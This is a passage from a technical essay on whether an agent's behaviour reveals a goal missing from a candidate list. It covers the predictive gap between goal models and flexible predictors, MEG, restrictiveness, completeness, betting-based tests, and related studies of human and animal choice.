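| Optimal, goal one square long | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal four squares long | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As expected, more random policies score lower. The difference between the columns matters more for the predictive gap. Because both columns use the same baseline, this difference shows how much better one goal model predicts than the other. When the agent makes 10 percent of its moves at random, the network's utility predicts 23.7 nats per episode better than the agent's true reward. This is probably because a soft-optimal agent rarely makes disastrous mistakes, while this one is as likely to blunder near the cliff as anywhere else. The network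 can partly make up for the wrong model of choice by distorting the utility. An observer who listed only the true reward would therefore find a gap of at least 23.7 nats with no goal missing.

The longer goal has a similar effect. The optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewards only those squares predicts it 16.5 nats better than the true reward does. MacDermott and colleagues explain that fewer policies do well on the narrower goal, so doing well on it is stronger evidence that the agent is aiming at it. An observer who trusted the score would wrongly conclude that the agent didn't care about the other squares.

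MEG also has the log π problem. If the utility can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. The score also depends on how finely the observer divides up outcomes and on where the agent spends its time. Two nearly identical policies can score very differently if one early choice leads them to different parts of the environment. Computing MEG requires running policies in the environment, so recorded behavior isn't enough.

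MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect its final goal only through some intermediate outcome, its MEG for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as for the final goal. They conclude that an agent with goals for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow. An observer who allows any utility over tomorrow's outcomes may therefore find no gap, even if next week's goal is missing from the candidate set.

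Because MEG starts from random choice, it doesn't show how much better a prediction could be. The mouse's 0.19 looks low next to the maximum of 0.69, but the other 0.50 is noise that no model could predict. An unconstrained predictor supplies a realistic upper end, since its advantage over guessing equals the goal model's advantage plus the gap:

| | Best goal model's advantage over guessing (MEG) | Perfect predictor's advantage over guessing | Gap |
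|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Agent that responds to the lamp | 0 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Agent that flips a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The goal accounts for everything predictable about the mouse and nothing predictable about the lamp agent. Economists call this share completeness.

### How much could the family have fitted?

A small gap can mean that the family of models contains the right goal, or that it would have fitted almost any behavior. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, proposed a way to tell which. They generate random behavior that meets a few basic conditions, fit the family to it, and divide the family's error by the error of a naive rule. The average of this ratio over many random data sets is the family's restrictiveness, which is 0 if the family fits all of them exactly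 and 1 if it never improves on the naive rule. When the models predict choice probabilities, the error is a KL divergence, as is the misfit of a goal model.

At the fork, a random behavior is a pair of probabilities of going right, one with the lamp off and one with it on, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Rewards that depend only on the corridor have an average misfit of 0.102 nats, compared with 0.193 for guessing. Dividing the first average by the second gives a restrictiveness of 0.53. Rewards that depend on both the corridor and the lamp have a restrictiveness of 0.

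Fudenberg and colleagues applied the test to prospect theory, which holds that people distort probabilities and value money nonlinearly. The data were the sure amounts that people considered equal in value to each of 25 lotteries. A version with three parameters achieved 95 percent of the possible improvement over predicting the lottery's average payout. But it also achieved 71 percent on random data in which better lotteries were never worth less, so its restrictiveness was only 0.29. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, concludes that the good fit to these lotteries could simply reflect flexibility. Similarly, a small gap is weak evidence about this agent's goals if the family would also leave a small gap on most random behavior.

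Measured restrictiveness depends on what counts as random behavior. When Fudenberg and colleagues varied the distribution slightly, the restrictiveness of prospect theory ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. Removing a parameter can make a family much more restrictive with little loss of predictive accuracy. Without the parameter for how people value money, prospect theory still achieved 91 percent of the possible improvement in prediction, and its restrictiveness rose to 0.49.

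A family of rewards can also be restrictive because the observer considers only some of its members plausible. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) examined three theories of choice between lotteries. It found that their formulas exclude little conceivable behavior, but the parameter values supported by earlier studies exclude most of what the formulas allow. When parameters were drawn from those values instead of fitted, prospect theory kept 66 percent of its predictive success, while another theory, disappointment aversion, kept only 3 percent. By analogy, an observer could allow a very broad family of rewards and still have an informative test, but only with good prior knowledge of which rewards are likely.

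Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines fit and flexibility in a single score. A model that predicts data well can be used to compress it, so Cueva prefers the family that gives the shortest description:

description length = −log(likelihood of the best-fitting member) + complexity

To calculate the complexity, one finds the highest likelihood the family can give to each data set that might have occurred, adds these up, and takes the logarithm. A family that could have fitted many different data sets therefore gets a larger complexity penalty. For 100 decisions at the fork, half with the lamp on, a standard approximation gives about 2.5 nats for the rewards that depend only on the corridor and 4.4 for those that also depend on the lamp. Including the lamp improves the expected fit by about 19 nats, far more than the 1.9 nats it adds to the penalty.

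Cueva's simulations suggest that held-out prediction doesn't fully correct for flexibility. They compare expected utility, in which people value money nonlinearly, with dual theory, in which they distort probabilities. Both versions have two parameters, but dual theory fits a wider range of behavior. When the data came from expected utility, two standard criteria that penalize theories for their number of parameters selected it only 48 percent of the time. Held-out prediction selected it 68 percent of the time, and description length 99 percent. The data sets were small, with 50 lotteries each, and one of the two theories was always true, which an observer looking for a missing goal can't assume.

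### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can, and that the difficulty of telling similar goals apart is only one reason. Most of their examples are variations on the mouse. If the grid contains no cheese, wandering at random looks the same as looking for cheese. MEG is then zero for any behavior, so a MEG of zero doesn't show that the mouse isn't interested in cheese.

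With two mice, the best move for each can depend on what the other will do. A model of a single agent treats the second mouse as part of a random environment, and modeling both properly quickly takes too much computation. Looking inside the agent may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. They acknowledge that other classifiers might have succeeded, but theirs did no better than chance.

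These are good reasons not to treat a score as a property of the agent alone. They matter less for a predictive gap, which means only that no goal in a named family, combined with the stated model of choice, predicts this behavior as well as the unconstrained predictor does. That claim can be true or false even if no one has settled what it means to want cheese. "Any cheese" and "this piece of cheese" count as different goals if they are different functions of the recorded outcomes, and we can tell them apart from the data only if the mouse sometimes has to choose between pieces. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings.

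Their objections still apply to inferring a missing goal from a gap. If one mouse holds back because it is watching the other, a flexible predictor can learn this pattern and beat a goal model that treats the mice separately. The gap would be real even though both mice want only the cheese.

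## How is the gap estimated, and what counts as large?

We could calculate the gap exactly at the fork with the lamp because we knew the agent's true policy. An observer must estimate it from recorded behavior alone. A positive estimate can come from chance or from a badly fitted goal model, so the observer also needs to know how often an estimate that large would arise if the agent's goal were on the list.

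### From recorded behavior to a number

The observer starts by setting aside whole trajectories (complete runs of behavior), not single decisions, for the final scoring. If an object's 18th and 20th moves are in the training data and its 19th is in the test data, a flexible predictor can get the 19th move right by recognizing the path. This raises the gap without showing anything about how the object behaves on other runs.

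To find out whether a pattern holds in new environments, the observer should set aside whole environments for testing, such as entire mazes. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) studied the first moves people make in simple games, and randomly assigned individual moves to the training and test sets. Splitting the data this way is easier to defend here because the choices were one-off and the players got no feedback between games. But the same games appeared in both sets, so the scores don't show how well the predictions would carry over to a new game. An earlier study by two of the same economists held out whole games to test this.

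Next, the observer fits the goal models to the training trajectories, using the best β for each goal. If the agent may have different goals on different runs, the observer should fit a mixture, calculating the probability of a whole trajectory under each goal and then taking a weighted average over the goals. Otherwise, an object that heads for a different balloon on each run would leave a gap even if all the balloons were on the list of goals. The goal models should also allow the agent to change goals during a run, because such changes accounted for the whole gap when Orseau and colleagues' object switched balloons.

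The observer then fits a ladder of predictors, each of which can use more information than the last:

| Predictor | What its predictions depend on |
|---|---|
| Uniform choice | Only the number of available actions |
| Action frequencies | How often the agent takes each action overall |
| Lookup table | The current situation |
| Markov model | The current situation and the last few actions |
| Recurrent network or transformer | The whole history so far |

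The gap compares the goal models with the best predictor on the ladder, but picking the best one by its test score would exaggerate the gap. The usual solution, which Liang describes, is to compare versions of a model on a separate validation set and keep the test set for the final score. When data are scarce, the observer can divide the trajectories into, say, ten parts and use each part once as the test set.

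Finally, the observer scores every model on the same held-out decisions and calculates the gap as the difference in scores. To get error bars, the observer draws trajectories at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, and then recalculates the gap. The spread of the gap over a thousand repetitions shows how much it depends on which trajectories happened to be in the test set.

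Drawing single decisions rather than whole trajectories can make the error bars far too narrow. For 100 independent decisions at the fork, the gap of 0.193 nats has a standard error of 0.055, so it is clearly above zero. But suppose the agent decides once per trajectory whether to follow its usual response to the lamp or do the opposite, and sticks to that choice for ten decisions. The 100 decisions then contain only ten independent choices, and the standard error rises to 0.175, so the same gap could easily be luck.

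### Simulating agents whose goal is on the list

One way to limit false alarms is to measure the gap for agents known to have no missing goal. The observer simulates agents that follow the fitted goal model in the same environments and produce as much data as the real agent did. The observer then repeats the whole procedure on the simulated data, including refitting the goal models and retraining the predictors. If at most nine of 199 such simulations produce a gap at least as large as the real one, a gap that large would occur about 5 percent of the time or less when no goal is missing.

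Many of the simulated gaps will be negative, because the predictor has to learn from data what the goal model already assumes. If they cluster around −0.05 nats per decision, even a gap of zero on the real data may suggest a missing goal.

Simulated gaps can also be positive. In Cueva's simulations, a wrong theory often predicted held-out choices better than expected utility did, because the data barely constrained expected utility's two parameters, which made its predictions for new choices unstable. A flexible predictor could outperform a goal model with poorly determined parameters for the same reason. Simulating agents would reveal this problem, and also whether the fitting method tends to miss the best goal.

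The weakness of the method is that it simulates only the fitted candidate. If the agent has another goal on the list, or a different β, the expected gaps could differ. Mixtures over goals are especially difficult because, if the agent has only one goal, the second goal in a mixture has zero weight and could be anything, so the standard theory of likelihood ratios doesn't apply. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) warns that standard methods based on resampling or simulation are not necessarily valid in such cases.

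### Betting against the goal models

Another method gives a guarantee that holds for any amount of data. Shafer (2021), in *Testing by betting*, proposes testing a probability model by betting against it. Anyone who believes the model should be willing to sell a bet for its average payoff according to the model. A bettor who multiplies their stake many times over has evidence against the model.

At the fork, the best goal model gives each corridor a probability of 0.5. The predictor gives the right-hand corridor a probability of 0.8 when the lamp is off. An observer who trusts the predictor can buy a bet that pays 0.8/0.5 = $1.60 if the agent goes right and 0.2/0.5 = $0.40 if it goes left. Under the goal model, the expected payoff is 0.5 × 1.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = $1, so $1 is a fair price. After each decision, the observer bets all the money on the next one. If eight of the first ten decisions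 go the way the predictor favors, the $1 grows to 1.6⁸ × 0.4² = $6.87.

Each bet multiplies the money by the predictor's probability for the action the agent took, divided by the goal model's probability for that action. The final amount is therefore the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the total gap over all decisions.

To see why a large ratio is unlikely when the goal model is true, write f for the predictor and g for the goal model. If the agent really follows g, the average factor by which one bet multiplies the money is

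Σ g(a|s) · f(a|s) / g(a|s) = Σ f(a|s) = 1

The sum runs over the available actions. No bet makes or loses money on average, so the average final amount is still $1, however many bets there are. The amount is never negative, so if it exceeded $20 more than 1 time in 20, those cases alone would bring the average above $1. A likelihood ratio above 20 therefore has a probability of at most 1 in 20. In general, a ratio above 1/α has a probability of at most α.

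This argument requires the predictor to give its probabilities for a decision before it gets any information about that decision. The decisions don't have to be independent. In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), an earlier version of Shafer's paper, new information can arrive before each bet, and the prices can depend on everything that has happened so far. This suits an agent that moves between situations and remembers its past.

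### From one candidate to the whole list

The observer doesn't know which goal and β to bet against. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, solve this problem by comparing the predictor with whichever candidate fits the test data best:

ratio = (probability the predictor gives to the test data) / (highest probability any candidate gives to the test data)

The predictor is fitted only to the training data, but the goal models can be fitted to the test data. If one of the candidates is true, the best-fitting candidate gives the test data at least as high a probability as the true one does. The predictor's ratio against the best-fitting candidate is therefore no larger than its ratio against the true one, which exceeds 20 at most 1 time in 20. So the same bound holds however many goals are on the list.

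This comparison favors the goal models, so the logarithm of the ratio will usually be smaller than the total predictive gap, which is computed with goal models fitted only to the training data. At the fork, refitting β to 100 test decisions reduces the predictor's 19.3-nat advantage by only about half a nat on average.

The bound fails if the observer's search misses the best candidate. The observer can try every combination when the list is short, as with the robot's 19 goals and nine values of β. For larger families, Wasserman and colleagues show that any upper limit on the best candidate's probability can replace the exact value.

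They also describe a version that lets the observer update the predictor after every decision, check the ratio, and stop as soon as it passes 20. If a candidate is true, the chance that the ratio *ever* passes 20 is still at most 1 in 20. Repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test this way would raise far too many false alarms.

At the fork, a predictor that already knows the agent's behavior gains 0.193 nats per decision and needs ln 20 = 3.0 nats, so it takes about 16 decisions on average. The actual average is a decision or two higher because the last bet usually overshoots $20. If the lamp is on for only one decision in ten, the gap is 0.073 nats and the figure rises to about 41. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that no test could do much better. For independent observations, any test that has a false-alarm rate of at most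 α and is certain to detect the difference eventually needs at least

ln(1/α) / KL(π, g*)

observations on average, where g* is the candidate closest to the agent's true policy π. A predictor that has to learn the behavior as it goes along needs more.

### What the guarantee costs

Universal inference often misses real differences that simulation would detect. Wasserman and colleagues compared the two methods on 200 numbers, testing whether they came from one bell curve or an equal mixture of two. Both methods kept false alarms below their limit of 10 percent. The universal test had almost none, but it detected the mixture reasonably well only when the curves' centers were more than two standard deviations apart. Simulation detected the mixture more often, but nobody has proved that it keeps false alarms below the limit, even with unlimited data.

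Strieder and Drton (2022) also find in *On the choice of the splitting ratio* that the universal threshold can be very conservative, and they study how to divide the data to lose less power. The result also depends on which random division is used. To reduce this dependence, the observer can repeat the test with different divisions and average the ratios. The bound still holds, because if each ratio has an expected value of at most 1, so does their average.

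Picking the largest ratio, or the best of several predictors by their test scores, would break the bound. An observer with five predictors can instead bet 20 cents on each. The total has to reach $20, so if four of the bets lose everything, the fifth predictor needs a ratio of 100. Splitting the money this way raises the log ratio that any one predictor needs by at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats.

Shafer suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention, and by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. These factors equal 1.6, 4.6 and 6.9 nats. A small factor doesn't show that the goal models are right, since bets based on a better predictor might have won more.

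Even a huge factor is evidence only against the list of goals and the assumed model of choice taken together. In CliffWorld, no goal was missing, yet the gap was at least 23.7 nats per episode, large enough that a bettor would typically reach $20 within the first episode.

### Significant gaps can be tiny

With enough data, a test will detect any gap, however small. A gap of 0.001 nats per decision produces a likelihood ratio of 20 after about 3,000 decisions. Since every goal model simplifies, an observer with a large data set should expect to reject all of them.

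*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* discusses W. F. R. Weldon's record of 315,672 throws of a die, of which 33.77 percent came up 5 or 6, compared with the 33.33 percent expected from fair dice. The statistician R. A. Fisher calculated that fair dice would deviate this much only once in 5 million times. But knowing the true frequency would improve predictions by only about 0.00004 nats per throw.

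In *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) asked hundreds of people to imitate a fair coin by making up sequences of eight flips. The final data contain 21,975 sequences from 471 people, who switched between heads and tails 52.7 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from a fair coin. A predictor that used only this switching rate would gain 0.0014 nats per flip, or about 220 nats over the whole data set. That total is overwhelming evidence against a fair coin, but the next flip is still almost as hard to guess as a fair coin's.

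### Completeness

A gap of 0.0014 nats would be trivial if the rest of the behavior were predictable. If the rest were pure noise, it would be everything there was to explain. Completeness expresses this difference by measuring the share of the predictable variation that a model captures:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of a naive rule − lowest achievable error)

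For goal models, the error can be the loss in nats, with uniform guessing as the naive rule and the best predictor's loss as the lowest achievable error. The formula then becomes

completeness = 1 − gap / (predictor's advantage over guessing)

Completeness is undefined for the agent that flips a coin, since there is nothing to predict. For the agent that responds to the lamp, completeness is zero when the lamp is on half the time and 62 percent when the lamp is on for one decision in ten. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with slot machines, the standard model is 56 to 69 percent complete, depending on which neural network is used as the best predictor.

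Fudenberg, Kleinberg and their co-authors introduced the measure for economic theories and later published the work as *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022). They estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table of people's typical responses to each lottery, game or sequence. This works only with many responses per entry. The table for coin flips had 128 entries, one for each possible run of seven flips, with an average of about 170 sequences per entry. With only a tenth of the data, the table predicted worse than guessing.

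| Task | Theory | Naive error | Theory's error | Lookup table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries | Expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Valuing lotteries | Prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| First moves, no action always worse than another | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| First moves, cooperation pays well | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 67% |
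| First moves, one action clearly best against a random opponent | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Imitating a coin | Drawing from an urn | 0.25 | 0.2494 | 0.2441 | 10% |
| Imitating a coin | Avoiding recent outcomes | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

Prediction error is measured as squared error for lotteries and coin flips, and as the share of wrong predictions for games. Unlike these errors, completeness can be compared across tasks.

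In one study, 179 students stated the sure amount they valued as much as each of 50 lotteries. Nearly all of prospect theory's seemingly large error in predicting these amounts comes from differences between people, which no model could predict from the lottery alone. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their answers to a few other lotteries, the lowest achievable error fell to 55.45, and prospect theory remained about as complete. So completeness is always relative to what the observer has recorded. A theory can also score high because it is flexible, and restrictiveness is a measure of that flexibility.

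Cognitive hierarchy theory assumes that some players choose at random and others respond to players who think fewer steps ahead. It predicted moves more accurately in games where cooperation yields high payoffs than in games where no action is always worse than another. But moves in the cooperation games were also more predictable, so the theory was about equally complete in both sets of games. It was almost fully complete when one action was clearly best against a random opponent. Testing goal models only in such easy situations could likewise make them look more complete than they would in harder ones.

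Scores are lowest for the task in which people try to imitate a coin. There are two main theories of how they do it. One holds that people act as if they were drawing heads and tails from an urn without putting them back, and the other that they lean away from recent outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues' 2017 study put the existing theories at about 15 percent. In the 2019 paper, a lookup table that used only the number of heads so far reached 59 percent, far more than either theory. The 2017 study also found that standard machine-learning methods came close to the full lookup table when they used features that earlier researchers had proposed, which suggests that economists had mostly identified the right information but combined it badly in their theories.

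Later comparisons have similarly mixed results. Many use a machine-learning model in place of the lookup table, and a weak model makes a theory look more complete than it is. In her 2025 review, Liang reports that economic models are nearly complete for valuing lotteries with two or three known outcomes, for some simple choices between risky options, and for average rates of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They are far from complete when people value lotteries with unknown probabilities, choose between pairs of lotteries, or play the same game repeatedly. In one study of repeated play, a leading model of learning was only about 30 percent complete. Liang considers it an open question whether anything systematic separates the successes from the failures.

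### No agreed threshold

Researchers haven't agreed on how large a gap, or how low a completeness score, should count as a warning sign. Shafer's factors of 5, 100 and 1,000 measure how strong the evidence is that a model is wrong, not how wrong it is.

An observer can choose a threshold by deciding how strong a missing goal has to be to matter, then simulating agents with a goal that strong. If the agent at the fork goes left 80 percent of the time when the lamp is on, the gap is 0.193 nats per decision. If it goes left only 60 percent of the time, the gap is 0.086. With a threshold of 0.1 nats, the observer would detect the missing goal in the first case but not in the second, however much data they collected.

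## How much of a gap reflects the predictor's capacity rather than a missing goal?

A gap can exceed any threshold even when no goal is missing, but on truly held-out data, the predictor's greater capacity alone doesn't produce one. Capacity is the range of patterns a model can represent, and an unconstrained predictor usually has more of it because it has far more parameters than a goal model. The expected gap is KL(π, g) − KL(π, f), where π is the agent's behavior, g is the goal model and f is the predictor. If g already matches π, the expected gap is zero or negative, however large f is.

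In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) tested whether a predictor's extra capacity creates a gap by itself. They simulated agents that followed standard models of learning, then fitted small recurrent networks to the agents' choices. These networks summarize the past in a few numbers, called units, and update them after every choice. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, while the standard models have 2 to 10. The best networks predicted new choices as well as the models that had generated the behavior, so the extra parameters neither helped nor hurt prediction.

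Capacity lets a predictor learn real patterns in the behavior that the goal model can't represent, and many of these patterns have nothing to do with goals.

### Causes other than a missing goal

The predictor may have learned a pattern that doesn't reflect a goal. For example, someone choosing among four keys may press them in order from left to right for a while, regardless of how many points each key gives. A predictor that uses the last few presses will predict the next one, but a model of someone who only wants to win points won't.

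The goal model may also have the right goal but the wrong account of how the agent pursues it. A chess player who looks two moves ahead will walk into traps that are three moves deep. A model that assumes perfect planning treats these mistakes as random, while a flexible predictor can learn that they happen whenever the trap is deep enough. An agent's false beliefs have a similar effect, as when a gambler sees a slot machine start paying more and expects it to keep improving. The model can also assume the wrong choice rule, which probably explains most of the gap of at least 23.7 nats per episode in CliffWorld.

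Sometimes the predictor has information that the goal model lacks. Suppose half the people in a group take the right-hand corridor 80 percent of the time, and the other half take the left-hand one just as often. A single goal model for the whole group gives each corridor a probability of 0.5. A predictor that is given each person's identity beats it by 0.193 nats per decision, even if both goals are among the goal model's candidates.

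Removing people's names doesn't solve this problem if the predictor still has their histories. After one choice, it should assign probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 to the same person repeating that choice, which already produces a gap of 0.066 nats. The gap approaches 0.193 nats as the history grows. Real groups can be even more mixed. *To each their own theory* compares more than 20 theories of risky choice on each of 300 people and finds that almost every theory is best for some of them.

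A badly fitted goal model also leaves a gap. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, so the best-fitting value of β is 0.69. If the observer's search stops at 0.35 instead, a perfect predictor beats the model by 0.043 nats per decision.

Finally, information about the test choices may leak into the predictor. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes an experiment on patience in which each offer depends on the participant's previous answer. A predictor that received the whole list of offers at once could infer each answer from the offer that followed it.

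### Giving both models the same information

An observer can rule out some of these causes by giving both models the same inputs. The slot-machine experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how much this can change the result. In each game, participants make four instructed choices, then one free choice in short games or six in long games. The models predict the first free choice.

Luo and colleagues report a pseudo-R², which is the share of the loss from guessing that a model removes. It was 0.217 for the standard model and 0.312 to 0.385 for the seven neural networks. These networks received each participant's identity as an input. The researchers also trained networks without it, and reported how often each kind of model predicted the choice correctly:

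| Model | Information about the participant | Accuracy in short games | Accuracy in long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, one fit for everyone | None | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Neural networks | None | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Standard model, separate fits | Own parameters | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Neural networks | Identity as an input | 81.9% | 75.9% |

Without information about who was choosing, the networks were about as accurate as the standard model, even though they could combine the rewards in far more complicated ways. Adding that information made them 2.8 percentage points more accurate in long games and 0.8 points in short ones, where the difference is within the margin of error. So most of the networks' gain in accuracy came from information about who was choosing.

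However, the standard model also had access to at least some of this information. For the comparison of log-likelihoods, Luo and colleagues fitted it to the same 80 percent of games as the networks and scored it on the same 10 percent. They say that both kinds of model predict at the individual level, which suggests that the standard model had separate parameters for each person.

But separate fits use this information inefficiently. Participants played about 122 games each, so a fit to one person's short or long games had only about 49 choices. The networks shared most of their parameters across participants, so each person's data could inform predictions for everyone else. In short games, separate fits made the standard model slightly less accurate than a single fit for everyone, which suggests overfitting.

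Overfitting can reduce log-likelihood much more than accuracy. Suppose someone chooses the left machine 80 percent of the time, but a model fitted to a few of their choices assigns that choice a probability of 0.99. Its predictions are still right 80 percent of the time, but its loss is 0.93 nats per choice, compared with 0.50 if it had assigned the correct probability. Part of the networks' advantage of 0.07 to 0.12 nats may therefore come from better estimates of individual differences that the standard model could also represent.

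A fairer baseline would be a hierarchical version of the standard model, which assumes that people's parameters come from a common distribution and pulls extreme estimates toward the average. Log-likelihoods for the networks without identity would also help, since Luo and colleagues report only their accuracy. For now, the evidence suggests that the gap has more to do with individual differences, and how well each model estimates them, than with complicated responses to reward.

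Luo and colleagues also let some networks carry their memory over from one game to the next. This didn't improve accuracy, which was 78.4 percent in short games and 73.0 percent in long ones. But the memory covered only the instructed part of earlier games, not the participant's free choices, so the networks had little chance to work out what kind of person was choosing.

Giving both models the same inputs rules out only extra information as the cause of a gap. The predictor may still do better by learning the agent's habits, planning limits or mistaken beliefs from those inputs.

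### Raising capacity until the gap levels off

The observer can also train increasingly large predictors. If the gap keeps growing, the smaller predictors were missing predictable behavior. If it levels off, the predictors' remaining loss is probably noise, and the predictor size at which it levels off shows how complicated the missing pattern is.

Ji-An and colleagues found that the gap levels off early as the predictor's capacity grows. They studied monkeys, rats, mice and people in six tasks in which the chances or amounts of reward changed over time. They compared their predictors with more than 30 existing models for the animals and more than ten for the people. Most of these are goal models as the term is used here, because they assume that the subject wants the reward. These goal models differ in their account of how the subject learns where to find it.

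The networks beat the existing models in every task. A network with two units best predicted the choices of two monkeys picking between two options whose reward probabilities sometimes swapped. For 17 mice in a more complicated task, the best network had four units. Networks predicting people's choices needed 5 to 20 units, perhaps because the tasks had more options, and networks with 50 units gave similar results. In some cases, adding units made the predictions worse because there was too little data to fit them.

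So the existing models were missing something simple, which Ji-An and colleagues could identify in one monkey. In standard models, an option's value fades toward zero if it goes unrewarded, but in the fitted network it drifted toward the value of the other option. When the researchers added this forgetting rule to a standard model, it predicted nearly as well as the two-unit network. Most of the gap for this monkey therefore came from a wrong assumption about memory, which could be corrected without changing the assumed goal of getting rewards.

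A small network isn't always enough to measure the full gap. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the network with two recurrent units had an advantage of 0.066 nats, little more than half the best network's 0.117.

Oh and Gobet varied capacity over a much wider range. They trained language models on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments and tested them on new participants. Increasing model size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters reduced the loss by only 0.019 nats per choice, while training on human choices had reduced the smaller model's loss by 0.203. The models differed widely on experiments that were not in the training data, so the small effect of size applies only to experiments that were.

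A plateau can also reflect the limits of a method. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the choices may contain patterns that their kind of training can't extract. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) reports that, in a large study of gambling choices, a neural network with no constraints from economic theory had a squared error of 0.0134, but a predictor built from many small decision trees reached 0.0096 using summary statistics of the gambles. It's therefore worth trying several kinds of predictor before treating a plateau as the noise floor.

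A plateau also doesn't show which information the predictor relies on. Oh and Gobet tested this in 27 experiments by removing parts of the text that described each experiment to the model. With only the participant's past choices left, the models did worse than guessing. Removing the instructions accounted for 12.5 percent of the total loss of information. Replacing the details of what participants saw and the results of their choices with vague phrases such as "some points" accounted for another 75.7 percent, and removing the sentences containing those phrases accounted for the rest.

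This is evidence that the models' success doesn't come mainly from people repeating themselves. But the test probably understates how well past choices can predict behavior. A predictor trained on past choices alone should do at least as well as chance, so the below-chance scores suggest that the models did poorly because the altered text differed from the complete descriptions they were trained on. A fairer test would retrain them on the reduced text.

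### Freeing the reward function, then the rest

If a goal is missing, a more flexible reward function should close much of the gap. The observer can test this by replacing only the reward function with a neural network and measuring how much the predictions improve. Replacing other parts of the goal model in turn then shows which assumptions the remaining gap depends on.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, did this for choices between two gambles. They collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. They then trained a series of networks, each less constrained by economic theory than the last, on about 90 percent of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

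The most constrained network assumes expected utility. It can learn any value for each amount of money, but it has to multiply each value by its probability and add up the results. The prospect theory network can also learn how people distort the probabilities. A "value-based" network can value a gamble in any way that doesn't depend on the alternative, and a "context-dependent" network can use all the information about both gambles in any way.

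*A Random Rule Model* repeated the comparison on the same data and reported the errors below, which are the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of choices for one of the gambles. The last column gives Peterson and colleagues' figures for how often each model predicted which gamble most people would choose.

| Model | What it can learn | Squared error | Majority choice predicted |
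|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The value of each amount | 0.0222 | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | Also how people distort probabilities | 0.0206 | 82.3% |
| Value-based | Any value for each gamble on its own | 0.0192 | Not given |
| Context-dependent | Any response to the two gambles together | 0.0134 | 84.8% |

Letting only the reward function take any form improved predictions a little. With enough data, the learned values for money predicted better than every formula economists had proposed, though they had a similar shape. But the expected utility model's error was still 0.0087 higher than the context-dependent network's. Allowing distorted probabilities accounts for 17 percent of this difference, and letting the model value each gamble freely accounts for another 16 percent. The remaining 66 percent comes from letting each gamble affect how people evaluate the other.

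If people cared only about the money they ended up with, this would mean most of the gap has nothing to do with their goals. But someone may also want to avoid regretting their choice, and how much they would regret it depends on what the other gamble would have paid. That would be a missing goal, and a reward function that depends only on the money received can't represent it. People may instead skip the calculation and just compare the best payoffs. Peterson and colleagues found that the payoffs of the other gamble mattered much more than its probabilities, which fits both explanations.

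These percentages depend on the context-dependent network being close to the best possible predictor, and it wasn't. Peterson and colleagues also built a "mixture of theories", which chooses between two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighting probabilities, depending on the gambles. When *A Random Rule Model* refitted the mixture, the mixture's squared error was 0.0114, lower than that of the far less constrained network, and the decision trees did even better.

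The original comparison also had a minor data leak, because Peterson and colleagues chose the learning rate using the test scores. *A Random Rule Model* used separate data to choose the learning rate for every model in the table, and the ranking stayed the same. However, it kept the original procedure for the mixture of theories, which may give that model a slight advantage.

A free reward function can't cleanly separate missing goals from other causes of a predictive gap. It can miss a goal if its inputs are too narrow, as with regret. It can also close the gap when no goal is missing, as in CliffWorld, where a distorted reward compensated for a wrong choice rule.

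### Adding memory and habits

The opposite approach keeps the goal fixed and adds parts unrelated to goals. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 617,871 choices by 862 people. On each turn, participants picked one of four options and won between 1 and 100 points. The payoffs drifted over time, so participants had to keep learning.

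The researchers first compared 48 versions of a standard learning model and kept the best one. This model estimates the value of each option and moves that estimate toward each new reward. A separate part raises or lowers the predicted chance that a person repeats their last choice, regardless of the reward it brought. The researchers then replaced parts of this model with neural networks and tested every version on people whose choices they had not used for fitting.

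They report results as percentages that correspond to the typical probability a model gave to the option the person chose. Taking logarithms gives approximate losses in nats:

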